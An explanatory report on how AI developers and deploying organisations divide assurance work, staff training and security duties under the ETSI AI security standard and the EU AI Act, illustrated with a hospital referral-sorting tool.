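# Who assures an AI system: how developers and deploying organisations divide staff training, security guidance and impact assessment

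## What does it mean to assure an AI system, and who takes part?

AI assurance is the work of gathering, judging and communicating evidence that an AI system is fit for a stated use. It usually involves at least two organisations, because one company builds the system and another body, such as a bank, council or hospital, uses it. The term began in accountancy and spread to cyber security and quality management. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) splits the work into measuring (collecting data on how a system functions), evaluating (judging its risks and effects, often against an agreed benchmark) and communicating the results to people inside and outside the organisation. The techniques range from workshops in which staff list what could go wrong to mathematical proofs that software meets a specification.

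Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, explains in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide for non-specialists, that assurance aims to help a decision maker see how much confidence a system deserves, and that a well-assured system can still fail. Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls, and that somebody must then accept. ETSI, a European standards body, warns in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls their makers and operators apply. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) report that a government official told them some decision-makers had turned away from the word "assurance" because it creates false confidence when nobody spells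 out the residual risk.

How much assurance a system needs depends on how likely it is to fail and how bad a failure would be. Dstl adds exposure, meaning how many copies run and for how long. Suppose a tool sorts family doctors' referral letters to hospital specialists into urgent and routine, and misfiles one urgent letter in every thousand. A clinic that receives 20 urgent letters a week will see about one error a year, while a hospital group that uses the same tool and receives 2,000 will see about two a week. The company that wrote the tool may know the error rate, but the hospital knows how many letters it receives and what a misfiled one does to a patient.

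### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers often set out the result of this work as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets stated claims in a stated setting. If the claims concern safety, they call it a safety case. The practice is long established in aviation, rail and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A very small case for the referral tool might run as follows.

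- Claim: at this hospital, version 4 of the tool sends no larger a share of urgent letters to the routine queue than the nurses who sort them now.
- Evidence: a trial in which the tool and the nurses separately sorted 2,000 of the hospital's past letters, and senior doctors then judged which letters had really been urgent.
- Argument: the 2,000 letters resemble the ones that will arrive next year, the doctors' judgement is a fair yardstick, and the version in the trial is the version the hospital will install, so the result of the trial should hold in use.

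Much of the difficulty lies in the argument. If the 2,000 letters all came from surgeries that send tidy typed forms, the trial results are still accurate, but they no longer support the claim. The comparison with nurses is limited because, as Lee and colleagues point out, many AI systems compete with human or automated arrangements that nobody formally certified, so a system found to be "no worse than before" may still have the same faults. Dstl also asks assessors to look for evidence against the claim by trying to make the system misbehave. If they find none, they have probably not looked hard enough.

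The claim in the example is deliberately limited to one hospital, one version and one task. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI that acts through machines such as robots, recommends limiting the top claim in any assurance case in this way. The claim should name the versions of the system and model, the tasks, the operating conditions, who has authority over what, and the acceptable level of risk. The finished case should also list the changes that would require the claim to be checked again. For the referral tool, some of this information would have to come from the software company and the rest from the hospital.

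The UK government's guide distinguishes the AI model, which has learned patterns from data, from the AI system, the product through which people use the model. It also separates both from the wider setting in which an organisation makes its decisions. For example, GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Good evidence about a model shows little about how it will affect a hospital's waiting list, because the result also depends on the screen design, the connections to other software and the habits of the staff.

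### The roles, and the trouble with "end user"

A developer is an organisation that creates or adapts an AI model or system. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. A staff user is a person within the deployer who works with the system or its outputs. In the example, this is the nurse or clerk who opens the sorted queue. Affected people are those for whom the outputs have consequences, whether or not they use the system. Here they are mainly the patients, most of whom will never know that the tool exists.

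Official terms match these four only roughly. In the definitions in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the closest term to "developer" is "provider", which also covers a company that commissions a system from someone else and sells it under its own name, even if it wrote none of the code. The Act also uses the term "deployer", but excludes people who use AI for private, non-professional purposes. ETSI calls the deploying organisation the "System Operator", a term that also covers contractors who install AI for other businesses. It adds a separate role, the "Data Custodian", for whoever controls data permissions and data integrity. ETSI defines "Affected Entities" oddly, as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on them. Read literally, this would exclude the patient whose letter went to the wrong queue. "Affected people" has its ordinary meaning here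 and includes that patient.

The term "end user" causes the most confusion. For ETSI, an end user is an individual, either an employee who uses AI at work or a consumer. In procurement and engineering, it often means the customer. Dstl, for instance, defines validation as checking a system against "an end user's need", and a bought system commonly has to meet the need of the organisation that ordered it. The word "user" has caused a similar problem in European legislation. In the European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a "user" was any person, public authority, agency or other body using an AI system under its authority. The final law uses almost the same wording to define "deployer".

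A hospital was a "user" in the 2021 draft, and its nurses are "end users" in the 2025 standard. Confusing the two can matter a good deal in a contract. A clause saying "the supplier will train end users" might oblige the software company to teach every nurse on every shift, or only to brief the three managers who will run the system. Below, "deployer" always means the organisation and "staff user" the person at the screen.

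### Why neither side can do it alone

The usual argument for dividing assurance is that developers and deployers know different things. EU lawmakers make this argument in recital 93, an explanatory passage in the AI Act (Council of the EU, 2024). They write that risks can come from how people use a system as well as from its design. Deployers are "best placed" to understand the actual use and the groups it may affect, including vulnerable ones, so they can spot serious risks that the developer did not foresee. For the referral tool, this knowledge might be divided as follows.

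| Subject | What the developer knows | What the hospital knows |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Which letters the model learned from, who labelled them urgent, and which specialties had few examples | What local letters look like: scanned faxes, home-made abbreviations, surgeries that write two lines |
| Errors | How often the tool failed in tests, and on what kind of letter | How long a misfiled patient waits, and whether anyone would notice in the meantime |
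| Security | Which attacks its testers tried, and which weaknesses it has not fixed | Which patient records the tool can reach, and who holds a password |
| People | What kind of reader the screens were meant for | Who sorts letters on a Monday morning, how rushed they are, and whether they dare overrule a computer |
| Change | When the next version comes out and what is different in it | When a clinic closes, a form changes or a new group of patients arrives |

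Developers and deploying organisations can share some of this knowledge. A developer can write down its test results, and a hospital can describe its letters. But Powell and Oswald, who interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia in 2023, found obstacles in both directions. Suppliers withheld information to protect trade secrets and lacked specific guidance on what their government customers required. Government bodies often understood the technology less well than the firms selling it. The interviews concerned national security, where secrecy is stronger than in most fields, but commercial confidentiality and a shortage of technical staff also occur in other fields.

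Organisations can share information more easily than control. If the hospital discovers that the tool does badly on letters about children, it can stop using the tool for children, but it usually cannot retrain the model. A developer that learns tired staff accept whatever the tool suggests can redesign the screen, but cannot put a second nurse on the shift. Even if one organisation had all the evidence, it would still need the other to carry out some of the remedies.

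A deployer sometimes has to test a product without relying on the developer. Powell and Oswald allow for cases in which the customer has no relationship with the supplier and must collect all the evidence itself. Dstl describes how a buyer who cannot see inside commercial computing hardware needs to do more testing from the outside. These tests give confidence only in the particular combination of hardware, algorithm and data tested, so the buyer must repeat them whenever one of the three changes. Buyers of AI software face the same limit, and may not learn that a change has happened. Lee and colleagues note that many applications run on a third company's large language model, which that company can update without notice. The hospital would then have tested a version of the referral tool that it no longer has. The tool's developer is also a customer in this arrangement, and depends on the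 model's maker much as the hospital depends on the developer.

The developer cannot do the whole job alone either. It can test the tool for its intended purpose, meaning the use it says the system is designed for, and try to anticipate obvious misuse, but it cannot examine the routines of every hospital that might buy the tool. The problem is greater for a general-purpose model, which other companies can build into many different systems, because most of its eventual uses do not exist when the developer runs the tests.

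An outside assessor is independent and sometimes brings skills that neither party has. The UK market for AI assurance is already sizeable. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government counted more than 524 companies, although specialist third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. These firms report that they also struggle to get information about the systems they assess, because their clients worry about confidentiality or fear that sharing too much would expose the system to attack. An assessor who sees only the developer's files knows no more about the hospital than the developer does.

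The lawmakers' phrase "best placed" calls for some caution. It is a judgement about who has the relevant knowledge, but an organisation can know a setting well without being able to turn that knowledge into evidence. A small clinic may know its patients by name and employ nobody who could design the trial of 2,000 letters. Divided knowledge is a good reason for both organisations to contribute, but either may need help with its share.

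One organisation can also hold both roles. A hospital whose own data team builds a referral tool is both developer and deployer, a case ETSI's definitions cover explicitly. Under the AI Act, a deployer also takes on a provider's duties if, for example, it substantially modifies a system in the Act's strictly regulated "high-risk" category, or gives a system a new purpose that moves it into that category. Merging the roles removes the contract and the trade secrets between developer and deployer, but the hospital's data team and nurses still know different things, and someone there has to combine what they know.

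### Where the division is hardest

Many tasks divide fairly naturally between the developer and the deployer. For example, the developer documents its training data, and the deployer decides who gets a password. Staff training, security guidance and impact assessment are harder to divide.

Staff training is difficult to divide because staff need to learn things from both the developer and the deployer. The developer knows how the tool tends to fail, but only the deployer can decide when staff may overrule it and whom they should tell.

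Security guidance is what a developer or deployer tells the people who run or use a system about using it securely. Giving it is difficult because a warning about a weakness often starts with the developer, and the deployer must pass it on in words that a user, such as a nurse, can act on before it protects anyone.

An impact assessment is a documented study of what a system's use could do to people, organisations or society. It is difficult because the deployer can find out who would be harmed by a mistake, but may depend on the developer to learn which mistakes to expect.

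## Which assurance requirements fall to the developer and which to the deployer?

ETSI's security standard EN 304 223 and the EU AI Act currently give the fullest division of assurance work between developers and deployers. The ETSI standard applies to almost any AI system but covers only cyber security. The Act's rules for high-risk systems also protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but only for a limited set of products and uses. Organisations can follow the ETSI standard now. The Act's high-risk rules are already law, but nobody has to comply with them until December 2027.

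### The ETSI standard

The standard began as British guidance. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for secure AI development, which 19 international partners endorsed. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) built on those guidelines. The code is voluntary, and the government planned from the start to submit it to ETSI as the basis of an international standard. In a consultation in the summer of 2024, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. ETSI published the first version of the standard in April 2025 and adopted the text as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard keeps the code's 13 principles in the same order and in nearly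 the same words.

ETSI lists 72 provisions under the principles. Provisions that use "shall" are requirements and those that use "should" are recommendations, so an organisation that claims to meet the standard can decline a recommendation but must meet every requirement that applies to it. European Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. For the hospital that buys the referral tool, the purchase contract would probably make the requirements binding.

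ETSI names the roles primarily responsible for each principle. In the table, "deployer" means ETSI's "System Operator". In the referral example, the data custodian might be the hospital's records department.

| Principle | Primarily responsible |
|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats and risks | Deployer, developer, data custodian |
| 2. Design the system for security as well as function and performance | Deployer, developer |
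| 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developer, deployer |
| 4. Enable human responsibility | Developer, deployer |
| 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developer, deployer, data custodian |
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developer, deployer |
| 7. Secure the supply chain | Developer, deployer, data custodian |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developer |
| 9. Test and evaluate | Developer, deployer |
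| 10. Communicate with end users and affected entities | None named; most provisions address the deployer |
| 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | Developer, deployer |
| 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developer, deployer |
| 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developer, deployer |

Eleven of the 13 principles fall to both developer and deployer, one falls to the developer alone, and none falls to the deployer alone. The 72 provisions are more specific, with about 20 giving a task only to the developer and about 11 only to the deployer. Even where both have to act, their tasks often differ.

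The developer has to document how it designed the system and how it plans to maintain it after release. If it trained the model on public data, it also has to document where the data came from, how it obtained them and how the model uses them. It needs these records because an attacker may have planted false examples in the data (data poisoning), and developers usually discover this after training, if at all. A developer that has kept the web address and collection date of each page can later check whether a reported attack reached its own data.

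The developer must also release cryptographic hashes for any model components it supplies. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. A hospital can recompute the hash to confirm that it has the file the developer released.

Developers have to write these records, but ETSI only recommends that they cover the system's intended scope, limitations and possible failures, and that developers make them available to deployers. However, under Principle 10, an outside developer must give the deployer the information it needs to guide its own staff users. A hospital could therefore insist on being told about known failures, but might never see the related design records.

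**Testing.** ETSI requires the developer to security-test every model, application or system before releasing it, and the deployer to test again before putting the system to use, "with support from Developers". Both must also re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. If the referral tool runs on another company's language model, the model's maker tests the model, the tool's developer evaluates it again and tests the finished tool, and the hospital tests the tool in its own setting. The hospital's test is useful because its copy can reach patient records that the developer's test version could not. But ETSI does not specify how much support the developer owes, and it only recommends that the developer share its test findings. A clinic with no security staff and an unhelpful supplier would still have to carry out its own test.

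**Updates.** The developer has to provide security patches "where possible" and notify the deployer, which then has to deliver the patches to staff users. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, and that they help deployers prepare for changes, for example by letting them try a new version early. The deployer also has to tell staff users before it updates a model. The hospital can do this for software it installs itself, but if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer decides when it changes and may not tell the hospital in time to warn its nurses.

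**Logging.** Deployers have to log what the system and its users do, so that incidents can be investigated. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that they analyse the logs for signs of an attack or a gradual change in the model's behaviour.

**Disposal.** An organisation that decides to retire a model or system must involve the data custodian and securely delete the relevant data and settings. If the hospital gives up the referral tool, it must delete them from its own computers. ETSI does not specify whether the developer must then delete the letters it kept for retraining. Data protection law may determine this, but the hospital would do better to settle it in the contract.

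### The AI Act's high-risk rules

The AI Act divides duties between a high-risk system's provider, usually the developer, and its deployers.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways a system can be high-risk. The product route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product must pass an outside assessment. The use route covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Examples on the Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, credit scoring, exam scoring and the safety components of robot-assisted surgery. The referral tool would come under the product route if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

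Most of the provider's duties are in Articles 8 to 17. The provider has to:

- run a risk management process over the system's life (Article 9)
- train and test the model on data that meet set quality criteria (Article 10)
- write technical documentation that shows regulators how the system complies (Article 11)
- build in automatic logging (Article 12)
- supply instructions for use (Article 13)
- design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14)
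- make it suitably accurate, robust and secure (Article 15)
- keep a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how the company designs, tests and changes its products (Article 17).

Under Article 8, the system must meet the requirements in this part of the Act, taking account of its intended purpose. Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the official text, makes the provider responsible for that compliance and requires it to put its name on the system or its packaging. Before sale, the provider also needs a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. For many systems, the provider does this check itself.

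The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties once the system is in use. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions and put competent people with real authority in charge of oversight, though it can organise its staff as it likes. Where it controls the input data, it has to make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. For the hospital, that might mean checking whether the scanned faxes it feeds the tool resemble the letters the tool was built for. The deployer also has to keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

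Deployers also have to monitor the system and report problems. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it has to suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. After a serious incident, it has to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Telling the provider first makes sense because other hospitals may be running the same version and only the provider has the full customer list.

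Article 26 gives deployers some duties towards people who did not choose the system. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. An organisation that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. Public authorities must also check that the system appears in an EU database, and may not use it if it is missing. Police forces that use AI to identify a suspect from recorded images generally need a judge or an independent authority to approve the search within 48 hours.

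### How a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on all of a provider's duties without writing any software. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out three ways this can happen to a deployer, distributor, importer or any other third party.

An organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system already on the market when it puts its own name or trademark on it, although its contract with the original maker can allocate the obligations differently. For example, a recruitment agency might buy a finished CV-sorting system, replace the maker's logo with its own and offer the system to employers.

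An organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it makes a **substantial modification** to it and the system remains high-risk. The Act defines this as a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Suppose a bank retrains a credit-scoring system on its own loan records and adds customers' spending habits as a new input. The bank becomes the provider if the original assessment did not consider such a change and the system may no longer meet the accuracy or data requirements. If the original provider had planned for yearly retraining within set limits, retraining within those limits would not count as a substantial modification.

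**Changed purpose.** The organisation changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it high-risk. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of a chatbot that a third party puts into service for a high-risk use. An employer that sets a general office chatbot to rank job applicants would be a likely case.

Whether that employer has changed the chatbot's purpose depends on how the maker described it. In the draft guidelines, the European Commission takes the intended purpose from everything the maker publishes, including instructions, contracts and advertising. If the maker presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose. In that case, the chatbot was high-risk and its maker was the provider from the start. A sentence in the terms of service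 that forbids recruitment does not exclude that use if the maker's own examples show the chatbot sorting CVs. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

After any of the three changes, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but it must still help the new provider. Under rules that lawmakers tightened in July 2026, this includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing. Regulators can now fine an original provider that does not cooperate. The original provider can still protect its trade secrets, which is one of the obstacles Powell and Oswald heard about in their interviews.

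The duty to help does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, an employer who ranks applicants with the provider's chatbot owes every duty of a provider, including evidence about training data it has never seen, but cannot demand the original provider's help. The employer probably could not comply and would have to stop using the chatbot for this purpose. That may be a sensible result when a chatbot is misused, but it puts most of the burden of proof on the organisation that knows least about the system.

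The provider of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with any company that supplies a model, tool or component for it on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. If the referral tool is high-risk, its developer needs such an agreement with the maker of the language model it uses. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless they are supplying a general-purpose model.

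### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The new dates depend on how a system comes to be high-risk:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as CV sorting and credit scoring
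- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

The dates apply to provider duties, deployer duties and the Article 25 rules alike. Lawmakers gave late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as the main reasons. Providers that follow "harmonised" standards are legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, records that standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management by providers, and the rest are still in development. ETSI's security standard does not yet carry this presumption, so a developer that meets all its provisions would still have to show separately that it meets the Act's security requirements.

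Many systems will not be covered by the high-risk rules when the new dates arrive, because the rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only after a significant change in its design. A system counts as on the market from the date the first unit of its type and model went on sale. If a private clinic bought a referral tool in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and the design had not changed significantly, neither the clinic nor the developer would have to meet the high-risk duties. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

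How long the exemption lasts in practice depends on how often developers redesign their products. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, points out that AI systems change frequently. A developer with an exempt product may have some reason to delay improvements that might count as significant, including ones that would make the product safer.

For regulated products, this division of duties could still change. By August 2027 the European Commission has to specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. It can then limit many of the corresponding duties in the AI Act, including most of the provider's duties but not the deployer's duties under Article 26. If the referral tool is a medical device, some of its developer's duties could therefore move into medical device law, while the hospital's would stay in the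 AI Act.

### Where the two schemes differ, and what they leave open

Under both documents, developers should record how they built a system and test it before release, and deployers should control its daily use. The documents differ on several other tasks.

| Task | ETSI standard | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Recording design and training data | Developer | Developer |
| Testing before release | Developer | Developer |
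| Testing in the deployer's own setting before use | Deployer, for security | Nobody clearly |
| Human oversight | Developer, deployer or both | Developer designs the means, deployer appoints the people |
| Keeping logs | Deployer | Whichever side controls them |
| Planning for security incidents | Both | No matching duty in Article 26 |
| Deciding whether a change calls for a new assessment | Developer, as a recommendation | Whoever makes the change, with guidelines still to come |

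The most serious gap is that neither the ETSI standard nor the AI Act clearly makes anyone responsible for testing the tool's accuracy on the hospital's own letters before use. The trial of 2,000 past letters described earlier would show whether the tool works on them. The hospital's test under the ETSI standard covers security, so a tool could pass it and still misfile letters. Under the AI Act, the provider tests the system for its intended purpose, and the hospital has to check its input data and monitor the tool once it is running. Article 26 does not require the hospital to measure accuracy on its own letters first. Medical rules or the hospital's own policy may require the trial, and a careful hospital would run it anyway.

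The AI Act divides human oversight fairly cleanly between the provider, which builds the means of oversight, and the deployer, which supplies people who have the authority to use them. ETSI is less clear, because it assigns the design, checking and maintenance of oversight measures to "Developers and/or System Operators". Under that wording, the developer of a hospital's referral tool can assume that the hospital will add a second check by a nurse, while the hospital assumes that the software already flags doubtful letters.

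Deployers have little right to see the developer's records under either scheme. The Act's technical documentation is for regulators and the outside bodies that assess products. A deployer receives the instructions for use, and can ask for the technical documentation only if it has become a provider. ETSI only recommends sharing, so a hospital that wants to examine the evidence behind a developer's figures needs a contract that gives it that right.

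The schemes also differ in how they treat organisations that adapt a system. Under ETSI's definitions, a hospital that adapts the referral tool becomes a developer as well as a deployer, and the original company remains a developer too. Under the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies the tool takes on the provider's duties, and the original company keeps only a duty to cooperate. ETSI notes that deployers can become providers under the Act "if they make changes to the system". This is broader than Article 25, under which a small adjustment that affects neither compliance nor purpose does not make the deployer a provider.

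The frameworks also differ in how they treat sellers in the middle of the chain. The UK government advises that firms which only sell models and components, without developing or deploying them, are unlikely to fall within its AI code, although its codes on software and cyber governance probably apply. The ETSI standard has no separate role for them either. The AI Act gives distributors their own duties and, as with the recruitment agency, makes a seller the provider if it sells a high-risk system under its own name. A hospital that buys through a reseller and relies only on the ETSI standard may find that the standard assigns no task to the firm it has a contract with.

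### Does the guidance tell each side what to do?

A common complaint is that AI guidance describes a good system without saying who has to do the work. If guidance says only "test the system regularly", the developer and the deployer can each leave the testing to the other. The UK government made a mild version of this point when it justified its code, arguing that organisations in the AI supply chain "require clarity" about which baseline security requirements they should implement. Suppliers had a similar problem, telling Powell and Oswald that they lacked specific guidance on what government customers wanted.

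ETSI names the responsible roles beside almost every principle and inside most provisions. This helps most where the developer and deployer have linked tasks. For patches, for example, it is clear that the developer has to notify the deployer and the deployer has to deliver the patch to its staff. ETSI has also published a guide with examples of how to implement the provisions, and a specification for checking whether a system meets them.

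The question has only a partial answer. Principle 1 places its duties on "organizations" in general, and a hospital that reads only the list of principles will find its role beside 11 of them but learn little about what it must do that the developer need not. The British code's examples can also mislead. Under the code's definitions, an organisation that builds an AI system and uses it in-house is both a developer and a deployer, but the code's table of typical cases lists such an organisation only as a likely developer. A hospital data team that relied on the table could overlook the deployer's duty to log what its users do. ETSI left the table out of the European standard.

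EU lawmakers responded to the same need for clarity in the 2026 amendments, which require the European Commission to issue guidelines on the deployer duties in Article 26. The Commission said in May 2026 that it was also preparing guidelines on Article 25, which would explain in more detail when each of the three routes applies. The amended law sets no deadline for either set of guidelines.

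## Who trains the staff who use the system?

Staff get most of their training from their own employer. Under the ETSI standard, every organisation trains its own people, and under the AI Act, both providers and deployers have to help their own staff understand AI. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to train its deployers where appropriate. Even without that duty, a hospital would need the developer's help to write a useful course on the referral tool.

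The word "training" covers three kinds of teaching, for different people:

- secure development, which teaches engineers to build AI software that resists attack
- general AI security awareness, which teaches all staff about current threats, such as an email with hidden instructions meant for a chatbot
- system-specific training, which teaches staff users and overseers how one particular system behaves, when to doubt it and what to do then.

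An overseer is a person the deployer assigns to watch a system and step in when it goes wrong. In the hospital, this could be the nurse who opens the sorted queue or a manager who checks a sample of letters each week.

### Security training under the ETSI standard

Principle 1 of the standard covers training, but only about security. ETSI requires an organisation to include AI in its cyber security training, review that content regularly and tailor it to people's roles. The organisation must also require all its staff to keep up with the latest AI-related threats and any proposed countermeasures. This includes staff who never use the referral tool, such as hospital porters. ETSI recommends spreading this news through several channels, such as bulletins, newsletters or an internal website.

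For engineers, the standard requires organisations to "provide developers with training in secure coding" and in system design for AI. Here "developers" almost certainly means individual programmers, whose own employer must train them, because ETSI capitalises the word when it means the organisations that create AI. On that reading, a hospital would not have to train its software supplier. A hospital that only buys software may have no programmers to train, but one that builds its own chatbot for health advice and appointments does. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written for the UK government, includes such a chatbot among its scenarios.

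Principle 1 does not require a developer to train the deployer's staff, or require anyone to teach them about the system's ordinary mistakes. A nurse could complete all the security training and know not to paste patient records into a public chatbot, yet never learn that the referral tool does badly on letters about children. ETSI addresses such limits through written guidance under Principle 10.

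### Three articles of the AI Act

The AI Act covers more than security, and spreads training over Articles 4, 26 and 9.

Article 4 concerns AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. It applies to providers and deployers of any AI system, not only high-risk ones. It originally required them to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, published by the think tank interface, points out that the Act did not specify what was sufficient and that the European Commission chose not to define it more closely.

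The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced the article. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI on their behalf, including the hospital's agency nurses. The measures must take account of what these people already know, where they will use the system and on whom. But no organisation has to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of AI literacy. Lawmakers said they made the change because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

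The duty therefore still rests with providers and deployers, each for its own people. The European Commission and the member states must support them, and the Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply. Its *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* describes an existing collection of more than 40 examples of courses, workshops and similar activities.

A hospital can now comply with the Act by making a suitable effort to train its nurses, regardless of how much they learn. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in its *AI literacy* guidance that the Act does not require a particular training format, a certificate or an "AI officer". It suggests starting with the basics of data and AI, then covering the organisation's own systems and finally training people for particular roles. It also recommends recording what each course covered, how long it lasted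 and who attended, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed.

Article 26(2) is stricter, but applies only to the deployer of a high-risk system. Cabral (2025), writing on the blog *EU Law Analysis* before the amendment, stressed that lawyers should distinguish it from Article 4. The text on the AI Act Service Desk requires overseers to "have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Overseers must be able to do the task, so a record of attendance would not be enough for a nurse who still cannot recognise a doubtful result. Training also cannot give an overseer authority. If a nurse needs a consultant's signature to move a letter to the urgent queue, and the consultant is in theatre, the hospital has a staffing problem that training cannot solve.

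Article 9(5), part of the rules on risk management, sets out the provider's share. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it must add controls for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the required information and, "where appropriate", training. To reduce the risks of using the system, it must consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and where the system is likely to be used. If a provider designed its screens for specialist nurses but sold the tool to clinics where receptionists sort the post, it would have to make the screens clearer, train the clinics' staff, or both.

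The Act does not explain when training by the provider is "appropriate". Because the article refers to training "deployers", a provider could probably comply by briefing the hospital's own trainers. A hospital that wants more training than that should require it in the contract.

| Training | Who learns | Under the ETSI standard | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure development | Engineers | Their employer must provide it | No specific duty in these articles |
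| General awareness | All staff (ETSI); people who operate or use AI (the Act) | Each organisation, on security | Each provider and deployer, under Article 4 |
| System-specific | Staff users and overseers | Each organisation, on security, tailored to the role | Deployer makes sure that overseers are competent; provider trains deployers where appropriate |

In 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed the starting dates of Articles 9(5) and 26(2) but left the articles otherwise unchanged. Until those dates, Article 4 is the only one of the three that applies.

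Few workers seem to have had any AI training. Scilife, a company that sells quality-management software, cites a survey by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training. In the eleven member states surveyed, only 15% of workers had done any education or training to build their AI skills in the previous year. This figure covers AI skills in general, so the share of workers trained on a particular system they use could be higher or lower.

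### A course for the referral tool

Suppose the hospital has bought version 4 of the referral tool and wants a half-day course for the nurses who open the sorted queues. It could start with the written instructions, but the European Commission's *AI Literacy* answers of 2025 advise that asking staff to read them might not be enough. Before it can plan better training, the hospital needs three things from the developer.

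The first is a list of the ways the tool fails, in terms a nurse can recognise. An overall accuracy figure is little help, because she cannot tell from it which letters to read twice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly questions what a benchmark score of 85% means to an everyday user, and suggests plain reports of how a model can be expected to behave. Such a report might state that the referral tool tends to miss an urgent letter when the worrying symptom comes in the last line, after a page of routine history.

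The hospital also needs to know which kinds of letters the developer lacks evidence on, so that it can't say how well the tool works for them. These might include handwritten letters, or letters from a specialty that rarely appeared in the training data.

Finally, it needs practice examples, and it depends on the developer most for these. If the system misfiled one urgent letter in a thousand, the hospital's doctors would have to check about 10,000 to find ten errors. Nurses in a small clinic encounter about one such error a year, so they cannot learn to spot it from experience. The developer can collect errors from its own tests and from all its customers, remove the patients' details and pass them on with the correct answers.

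With this material, the course could run as follows.

1. Each nurse sorts 40 practice letters without the tool.
2. She then sees the tool's answer for each letter, of which ten are wrong, and decides whether to change her own.
3. The trainer goes through the ten errors and explains what they have in common.
4. The nurses repeat the exercise with fresh letters, including some from local surgeries.
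5. Each nurse practises overruling the tool on the hospital's own system, and reports the error to the right person.

The trainer should count both the wrong answers that a nurse accepts and the correct answers that she rejects. For example, a nurse might accept six of the ten wrong answers and reject one of the 30 correct ones before the explanation, then accept three wrong answers and reject nine correct ones afterwards. She would be catching more errors, but only because she had become more suspicious of every answer. At work, where almost every answer is right, she would move far more letters out of the correct queue than into it. To avoid encouraging this suspicion, the trainer should also tell the nurses that the exercise contains many more errors than they will meet at work.

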